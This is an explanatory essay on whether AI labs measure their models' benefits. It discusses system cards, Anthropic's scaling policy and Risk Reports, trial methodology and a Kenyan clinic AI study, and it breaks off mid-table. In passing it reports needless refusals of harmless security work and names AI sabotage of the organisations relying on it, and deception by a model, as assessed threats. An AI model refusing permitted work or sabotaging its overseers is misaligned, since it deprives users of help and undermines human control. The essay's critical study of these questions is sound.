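# Should safety-focused AI labs also measure the benefits of their models?

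## What labs test, and what counts as measuring a benefit

AI labs, the companies that build models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, test each new model before they release it. They publish many of the results in a *system card*, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Some labs present themselves as focused on safety, and much of what they publish concerns danger, such as whether a model could deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. They publish far less on whether their models make people healthier, better educated or more productive.

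Does this imbalance distort decisions, such as whether a lab holds a model back or a government restricts one? If so, who should correct it? The labs have the data and the money, but they also sell the product whose benefits they would be measuring.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Testers can evaluate a model that answers medical questions in three ways. A *harm evaluation* checks whether the model can or does cause damage. Testers might look for answers that recommend a lethal dose, or pose as a poisoner asking for help. A *capability evaluation* measures only how well the model does a task, such as a medical licensing exam. A *benefit evaluation* measures how much better off people are with the model than they would have been without it. An exam score doesn't measure this, because no doctors or patients took part in the exam.

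It takes more evidence to show that a model reduces doctors' errors than to show that it does well on a medical exam, and more still to show that it helps patients recover. The exam requires only the model and an answer key. To measure errors, researchers have to observe some doctors working with the model and others without it, and have other doctors judge their decisions. A model with an excellent exam score may not reduce errors, because doctors may ignore it or trust it when it is wrong. Fewer errors may not lead to more recoveries either, because many patients get better whatever the doctor decides, and some cannot afford the right drug when it is prescribed. To measure recovery, researchers must follow up with patients weeks later, and they need many patients because a better decision changes the outcome for only a few.

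The gap between test scores and real use also exists outside medicine. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are a poor guide to how AI systems perform once people use them. For example, computer code may work, and so pass the test, but users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. They report that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. That figure is three years old, but the most recent system cards still consist largely of tests on the model alone.

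### The tests in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives an example of what a lab tests. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is the version for the general public, and Mythos is the version for vetted users, with looser safeguards. The table below sorts the lowest-level headings in the card's contents list that name a test or a set of results. It leaves out introductions, methods, discussions and one incident report.

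| Chapter of the card | Headings | Pages | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks (weapons, automated AI research) | 8 | 31 | Harm |
| Cybersecurity | 9 | 14 | Harm |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 | 18 | Harm (8), needless refusal (1) |
| Agentic safety (the model acting with tools) | 7 | 13 | Harm |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 22 | 49 | Harm (21), needless refusal (1) |
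| Model welfare (the model's own possible interests) | 9 | 27 | None of the three |
| Capabilities | 35 | 40 | Capability |

That makes 53 headings for harm, 35 for capability and none for benefit. The count is rough, because one heading may cover a dozen tests and some headings could go in either category. For example, designing RNA sequences is listed under catastrophic risks and designing proteins under capabilities, although both skills are useful in medicine. Still, Anthropic spends 40 pages on what the model does well in software, law, office work, mathematics and biology, so the common complaint that labs track only harms is wrong as stated.

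BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, estimated that about half the evaluations in major model releases test general capability and half test dangerous capability. It does not list the releases or explain how it counted. Its "dangerous capability" is also narrower than "harm" in the table, since much of Anthropic's alignment chapter concerns what the model does unprompted rather than what it could help a criminal do. If only the chapters on catastrophic risks and cybersecurity count as dangerous capability, the table has 35 headings for general capability and 17 for dangerous capability. Benefit evaluations are missing from both BlueDot's count and the table.

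For healthcare and "user wellbeing", Anthropic tests the model's responses but does not follow people to see how they fare. The card's healthcare section consists of two versions of HealthBench, a benchmark on which graders score the model's answers to health questions. The wellbeing tests examine how the model responds to a person in distress, and cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

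The closest thing to a benefit evaluation is in the chapter on catastrophic risks. Anthropic regards a sharp acceleration of its own AI research as a danger, so it estimates how much its models speed that research up. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites a November estimate from METR, an outside group that tests AI models, which put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, though possibly as much as 3. Such estimates compare people's productivity when they use a model with what it would have been without it. A lab can evidently attempt them when a judgement about risk depends on the result.

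Benefits to everyone else appear mostly as examples in launch announcements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped the company's engineers with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". These are real achievements, and the word "otherwise" makes a claim about what would have happened without the models. But a list of successes does not show how much a typical user benefits, or how often the same models waste users' time.

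Outside checks on published scores are also rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results on 5,816 models and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. So even for capability evaluations, the simplest of the three kinds to repeat, usually only one organisation has reported a score.

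### Needless refusals

A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Labs test for this by asking the model benign questions on sensitive subjects and counting the refusals. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused such questions, but that the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless security work "out of an abundance of caution".

Refusal tests measure a drawback of safeguards by counting the requests a model refuses. A low refusal rate shows that the model answered, but not whether its answers helped anyone. Of the models Anthropic compared, Claude Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks can serve attackers as well as defenders), but it also refused malicious requests least often. To judge whether that trade-off was good, someone would need to estimate how much damage the malicious requests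 would do, which labs work hard on, and how much the extra help is worth to people who defend their own systems.

### BlueDot's proposal

BlueDot proposes "beneficial evals" to fill what it sees as a gap in the cards. It wants labs to test how well models perform tasks that protect people: defending networks and patching weaknesses, speeding up vaccine development, checking facts, and assisting AI safety research. Test-builders could take a completed safety project, see where a model fails to reproduce it, and turn the failures into test items. Or they could ask safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool falls short. BlueDot points out that labs can also train models on a scored test, using the score as the reward, so a good test of vaccine design might produce a model that is better at it. It wants useful abilities to grow faster than dangerous ones.

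One difficulty with the proposal, which BlueDot acknowledges, is that a test labelled as a safety test may measure only general skill. In its example, better Python programming is a general capability, while skill with a specialised tool for inspecting a model's internals removes an obstacle in safety research.

Despite the name, BlueDot's tests would be capability evaluations in the sense used here. A high score on patching would show that the model can patch, but one would have to study hospitals to find out whether those with access to the model suffer fewer break-ins. The tests could change what labs aim for in training, which is a good reason to build them, but they would not fill the empty row in the count above.

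### How researchers measure a difference

Every benefit evaluation depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the AI tool. Researchers estimate it by comparison because they cannot observe it directly. For example, a patient's first visit to a doctor cannot happen both with and without the tool.

The clearest recent account of how to set up the comparison comes from the study of harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want labs to measure "uplift", the extra ability to do damage that a model gives a person who already has a search engine and ordinary software. They recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is a ratio,

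U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone),

and nothing in the arithmetic restricts it to harm. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 60 of 100 test cases correctly, the model alone 80, and doctors with the model 75. Then U is 75/60, or 1.25, and the doctors have gained. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a ratio for synergy, in which one divides by the better of the two working separately. Here that gives 75/80, about 0.94: the doctors and the model together did worse than the model by itself. Without the model-alone condition, nobody would have noticed.

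Comparing two groups is misleading when they differ from the start. Doctors who volunteer to use new software, for example, may be younger or more careful than those who don't. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers decide by chance which people or whole clinics get the tool. They can then attribute later differences between the groups to the tool, within a margin of error that shrinks as the trial grows.

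The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not people use it. Suppose a health service offers a model to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, and only half of those doctors use it. If the group offered the model makes 4 fewer errors per 100 visits than the other group, the intention-to-treat effect is a reduction of 4 errors per 100 visits. If the offer made no difference to the doctors who ignored it, all of the improvement came from those who used the model, and the effect on them was 4 divided by 0.5, or 8 fewer errors per 100 visits. This second figure, which a vendor will prefer to quote, is the *treatment-on-the-treated effect*. A ministry considering the tool for every clinic should plan on something nearer 4.

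A *surrogate outcome* is something easy to measure that stands in for what matters, as the doctors' error rate stands in for recovery. Surrogates save time and money, but they are safe to use only where earlier research has shown that the two are correlated. New models appear faster than anyone can run trials on people, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to harmful uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. The same method could work for benefits, but only after someone had run enough benefit trials to establish the relation.

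*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan, including its main outcome measure, before the data are in. A researcher who measures twenty outcomes will probably find one that looks good by luck, and preregistration prevents them from presenting it as the main result. This matters more when the researcher's employer sells the product. The details of harm studies might help an attacker, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes hold the plans in a secure register and review the methods beforehand.

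Labs have not always met these standards in their work on harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, includes two uplift trials in biology, but Vaccaro and colleagues criticise earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups. A more recent exercise relied on estimates instead of a randomised comparison with a group working without the model. Mowshowitz quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought that they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

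Academic researchers who study how people work with computers, by contrast, have applied controlled experiments almost exclusively to benign uses, such as writing and medical decisions, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. The shortage of benefit evidence is therefore much greater in what labs publish at release than in research as a whole.

### Why labs began with harms

The most obvious reason to test for dangers first is that the worst case is so severe. A model that helps someone start an epidemic does irreversible damage, while a delay in learning that a model saves office workers an hour a week does little harm by comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore accept more false alarms in their statistics to miss fewer real dangers, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science.

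Harm tests also suit the weeks before a release. Testers can push a model to its limit in a laboratory to estimate the most it could do for a determined attacker. A benefit is usually an average over ordinary people using the model as they normally would, and most of them do not have it yet. Labs have committed to harm tests in their safety frameworks, the written policies on which dangers they test for and how they respond. Anthropic also cites legal duties in California and the European Union to assess serious risks.

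The argument from timing has limits, because some harms, like benefits, appear only in use. Weidinger and colleagues note that American health authorities learned of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination from reports filed once the vaccine was in use. The authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. A lab that followed its users after release to catch such harms would already have much of what it needs to study benefits, though it would still need a comparison group.

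## Anthropic's policy of weighing risks against benefits

One aim of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. The policy is voluntary and covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through its usage rules and other research.

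To pursue that aim, someone at Anthropic has to judge how large the benefits are. The policy contains detailed instructions for judging risks but almost none for judging benefits.

### From a limit on risk to a weighing

The first version, from September 2023, matched each level of capability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. This rule required no estimate of benefits, because the company would have to pause however useful the next model might be.

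Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. Previously, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if a careful company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

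*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some readers. It replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but the new policy also gives benefits a larger role. Anthropic may now go ahead at a level of risk it would once have refused. That needs some justification, which the policy bases on the "corresponding benefits to the world".

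The policy still has two firm limits, set out in an appendix on competitors, for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Benefits don't affect either commitment. They matter most in the case neither covers, a close race against less careful rivals.

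Anthropic can also pause when neither limit applies, as it did on 30 November 2026. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### What a Risk Report must contain

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which is published with a single model, a Risk Report covers all the company's public models and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assesses, present its test results for each model, and describe its protections and how well they work. It must then estimate the risk that remains, both from each threat and overall.

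The policy names four threats that every report has to cover:

- known types of chemical and biological weapons
- new types of such weapons
- AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them
- AI that automates research, above all research on AI itself

For each one it describes a threshold at which a developer should have stronger protections. For example, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February.

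The policy's instruction on benefits is a single sentence under the heading "Risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic commits to explaining "whether, and if so why, we believe the identified risks are justified" by benefits. The sentence does not define a benefit, specify who should receive it, or require a comparison with what would have happened without the model. It also does not state what the company will do if the benefits turn out too small.

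| | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects to cover | Four named threats, at a minimum | None named |
| Thresholds | A written definition for each threat | None |
| Evidence | Capability and alignment tests for each model | None specified |
| Judgement required | Remaining risk from each threat, and overall | Whether benefits justify the risks |
| Updates between reports | Required when a new model is significantly more capable or risky | None required |
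| Outside reviewers' expertise | Tests for dangerous capabilities | None required |

### Marginal risk

The policy calls for more on benefits only when Anthropic defends a decision by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that competitors' systems pose anyway. The policy's term for this is "marginal risk analysis."

Suppose that attackers using other companies' models have a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that releasing Claude would raise this to 2.1%. The absolute risk is an alarming 2.1%, but Claude's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, so withholding Claude would leave almost all of the danger in place. This argument for release is sound for one company, but every company can use it. If each considers only the 0.1 points its own model adds, they will all release their models, and none will take responsibility for the total risk.

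Anthropic has put some safeguards on the argument that its models add little to the overall risk. It says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little, its report must also compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report must analyse the benefits, "if any", of keeping Anthropic's existing models or advancing the frontier of capability. For this analysis, the policy mentions the company's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, but not patients, pupils or workers.

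The argument also changes who has to approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. Relying heavily on benefits does not trigger this requirement. If Anthropic judged a risk to be considerable but worth taking for the good its models do, and made no argument about competitors, the two executives could approve the report by themselves.

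### Other companies' frameworks

In 2025, the frameworks of three other large developers differed in how much they considered benefits. Meta's was the closest to Anthropic's. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed to considering benefits alongside risks when deciding how to develop and release a model. It acknowledged that such judgements are partly subjective, and argued that considering benefits helps it choose safeguards that keep a model useful.

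The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made release depend on danger alone. Once a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The company followed the same logic in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise tied the release of its most dangerous models to an argument that they were safe enough. Benefits appeared mainly as a reason to avoid excessive security, which can slow innovation and narrow access.

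A company that decides on danger alone can leave benefits unmeasured without contradicting its own policy. Anthropic has set itself a harder task.

### The benefits Anthropic has claimed

Anthropic's first report under the new policy, the *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers the four threats in 74 pages. It rates the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage and known types of weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The section on benefits takes about four pages, and the risk-benefit determination is a single paragraph.

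Anthropic sorts the benefits under three headings, the first of which is extra effort on especially beneficial uses. It offers charities discounts of 70–75% and has a team that gives socially beneficial users the kind of support its biggest customers get. It has also built tools that connect Claude to scientific literature and genomics software, and more than 10,000 scientists had used the literature connectors in the previous 28 days.

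These figures describe what Anthropic provides and how many people use it, and none of the evidence in the section is an outcome study. A discount shows how much revenue the company gives up, but not whether the charity then helps more people. The number of scientists shows that the connectors are popular. Anthropic says it believes the genomics tools let Claude make "significant contributions" to research, but it does not compare laboratories with and without the tools.

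The other two headings concern making AI safer. Anthropic says other developers can copy its safety methods more easily once it has made them cheap enough for a competitive company to use. Its examples include Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, and Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. It also says its position gives it credibility when it warns the public or advises lawmakers, as it did when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law. These benefits could be large, but they are reductions in risk. Measuring them would require estimating how much more dangerous the industry would be without Anthropic, which the company does not do.

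Anthropic concludes that developing and releasing its models has passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because this keeps the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". The judgement therefore depends on future opportunities as well as on anything the models have already done.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* is much more detailed on risk. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, runs from page 17 to at least page 83 and builds its argument from eight numbered claims. For new biological weapons, Anthropic attempts a numerical estimate, which Mowshowitz sets out in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at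 5–20% per decade. For a single group, multiplying the three high figures gives 1 in 500, and multiplying the low ones gives 1 in 200,000. The report's overall range is 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000, ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are far too low, and he can say which ones and why because Anthropic wrote them down. Anthropic also put a dollar figure on the threat, noting that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions.

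The August section on benefits, as Mowshowitz summarises it, lists the company's actions. Anthropic delayed the wider release of its Mythos Preview model and restricted access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. It refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and supported several state laws on AI. It also worked on its models' character and welfare, published information about risks, and accepted outside scrutiny. Of the eleven items he lists, only "beneficial deployments work" clearly concerns benefits to users, though Glasswing may also have protected people whose software it made safer. Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

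Mowshowitz doubts that the section belongs in a risk report. He grants that several of the claims have some merit, but finds the record "far short of what we would have hoped". He writes of the conclusion that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this". His complaint is about who makes the judgement, so better data would not entirely resolve it. But an outsider with figures could at least redo the calculation, as he did with the estimate for biological weapons.

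### Benefits of the model or of the company

In the February report, Anthropic deliberately counts only its "differential impacts", those beyond what the industry as a whole would achieve. Under this strict standard, if a nurse saves ten hours a month with Claude but would save nine with a competitor's model, only one of the ten hours she gains from AI counts as Anthropic's impact.

Risks and benefits have to be measured on the same basis. Marginal risk excludes the danger that would exist without Anthropic, so it should be compared with the marginal benefit of one hour, while absolute risk should be compared with the full ten hours. A company that compared its marginal risk with the full ten hours would make itself look much better than it is. Anthropic avoids this mistake by excluding benefits that competitors would have provided, but it does not estimate the benefits that are left.

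It also explains why so little of the section concerns patients or pupils. They might get many of the same benefits from ChatGPT or Gemini as from Claude. Anthropic thinks competitors could not easily replace a safety-minded company at the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the company can make AI less risky overall than it would be without Anthropic, because good practices spread to competitors. His evidence comes partly from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

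Amodei is well placed to notice this, but he is also defending his own strategy, and he does not list the practices or say what the other companies then changed. Researchers could check by recording when Anthropic adopted each practice and when its competitors followed, then comparing whether practices it never promoted spread more slowly. The result would be rough, since companies also respond to laws and public pressure, but it would test the benefit that Anthropic's case depends on most.

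In February Anthropic acknowledged that its frontier models may also speed up other developers, who can train on their outputs, learn from leaks or attract more investment once Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for writing laws, but Anthropic argues that it might also reduce risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company said it was not obvious whether speeding up AI does more good than harm.

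This uncertainty affects the whole weighing because being at the frontier produces both the benefits Anthropic claims and the acceleration it worries about. If acceleration does serious damage, it could outweigh all the listed benefits. Anthropic mentions acceleration in the risk-benefit determination only as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". Amodei concedes the tension, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

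The difference between a model's benefits and a company's is clearest when nobody outside the company can use the model. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in August a system called "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Since hospitals and schools couldn't use Model 2 directly, any benefit to the public had to come through Anthropic's own work, such as better safety research or better later products. A misaligned or stolen model can still do damage without being released, which is why the policy extends Risk Reports to some internal models.

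### Whether low risks excuse thin evidence

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its brief treatment of benefits. If the risks are very low, even modest benefits outweigh them, and measuring the benefits precisely would not change any decision. The company made this argument in February and added that the section "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise".

Studies of outcomes take a long time, so a company that starts them only when the risks have become serious will have to weigh those risks against the benefits before the results arrive.

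Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as very low in February. By August, Mowshowitz notes, it had raised the rating to "low" and was less confident in it. The evidence of benefit did not grow correspondingly. By his account, the August section was still a record of the company's conduct.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic wants independent experts to review its Risk Reports. Its policy is to choose people with significant experience evaluating dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and good reason to be candid. It asks them whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, how rigorous the reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the passages Anthropic removes from the public version. Anthropic does not ask them to assess benefits. A reviewer could still dispute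 the risk-benefit determination as a key claim, but an expert on biological weapons has no special knowledge of whether a chatbot improves medical care. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. It must also arrange a review, public or private, of all or part of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

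METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. When it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on the February report, it had a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public report. It also had a draft of an internal Anthropic review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

It reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

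METR had far more access, including to extensive data that Anthropic had not made public, when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That result is useful because outside reviewers with access to internal data accepted one conclusion and cast doubt on another. All three reviews covered only a single section on risk, so none assessed the benefits section. Reviewers with similar access could have asked what the 10,000 scientists did with the connectors, or whether the charities that received discounts kept using Claude after the first month.

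### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic publishes more about benefits separately, in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public good. The report measures the company against five goals. Three concern safety, safety rules and democracy. The other two are that AI makes people more prosperous and that everyone shares in the gains.

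Daniela Amodei, the company's president, gives several examples in the foreword. The World Health Organization's Africa office now takes under an hour, instead of up to a day, to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said more time for life outside work.

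The Ebola example comes closest to a benefit evaluation, because it compares the time taken with and without Claude. Saving most of a day on each report probably helps the people fighting the outbreak, but a quicker report is a surrogate outcome, and we can't tell from the foreword whether help reached patients sooner. The count of security flaws is also a surrogate, since a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. The survey measured people's hopes rather than changes in their lives.

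In Burkina Faso, a team with the aid organisation International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinics' paper registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is now investigating the difference. Claude helped people see a problem that may have been causing deaths, which is valuable in itself. To find out whether the dashboards led more women to give birth with a health worker present, researchers would have to compare these clinics with similar ones that still used paper.

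## A clinic tool in Kenya, measured twice

Researchers made that kind of comparison at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where they measured the same tool twice in 2025. In the first study, which OpenAI funded, clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors. In the second, which the Gates Foundation funded, researchers followed patients for two weeks and could not show that the tool had helped them.

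### How AI Consult works

Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. The officer types notes into an electronic record during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, Penda's tool AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without the patient's name. The model returns a reason, a suggestion and one of three colours:

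- Green means no concerns. The officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A message pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

Officers can keep their original decision even after a red alert. Patients never see the tool, unlike people who consult a health chatbot themselves.

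In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's suggestions helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

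An earlier version, from 2024, gave advice only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version automatic, but it then produced too many alerts. In testing, red alerts kept appearing for small gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

### Fewer errors in the records

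*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, chosen at random. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Penda's clinics serve different populations, so choosing within each clinic kept the two groups similar.

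The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits for the group with the tool, while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits. This doesn't affect the error rates, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

For that sample, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March on, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

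These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which is a large improvement for a piece of software if the physicians judged errors correctly. But the physicians often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

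The 13% reduction in treatment errors reflects the combined effect of the tool and coaching. In February, before the coaching, the tool had cut treatment errors by only 4%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as their colleagues without it. Penda could compare the two groups because it ran the tool silently for the second group and recorded the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool, told them how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used it well. The share of these clinicians' visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

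Some of the improvement may also reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians saw only the record, so they could count it as an error if a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write it down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps, and by the end of the study, notes were typically 600 characters long in the group that had it and 490 in the other group. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the records instead, it identified 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. The researchers suggest that this figure may be larger than the physicians' because clinicians had been revising their notes to address feedback from a similar model.

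Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### What happened to the patients

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients. In March 2025, PATH, the trial's non-profit sponsor, had published a summary, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, that set out what they would measure.

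The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each possible failure. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

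The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, excluding those the researchers could not reach and those who had seen several clinicians. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point opposite ways

On those counts, patients did very slightly worse with the tool. The odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 102/4,591 with the tool and 94/4,560 without it. That gives an odds ratio of about 1.08, or 8% higher odds of failure with the tool. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds.

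Both figures can be correct, because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. Suppose that a tool cuts failures by a quarter everywhere, but most patients with the tool attend a clinic where failures are common:

| Invented example | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 135 of 3,000 (4.5%) |
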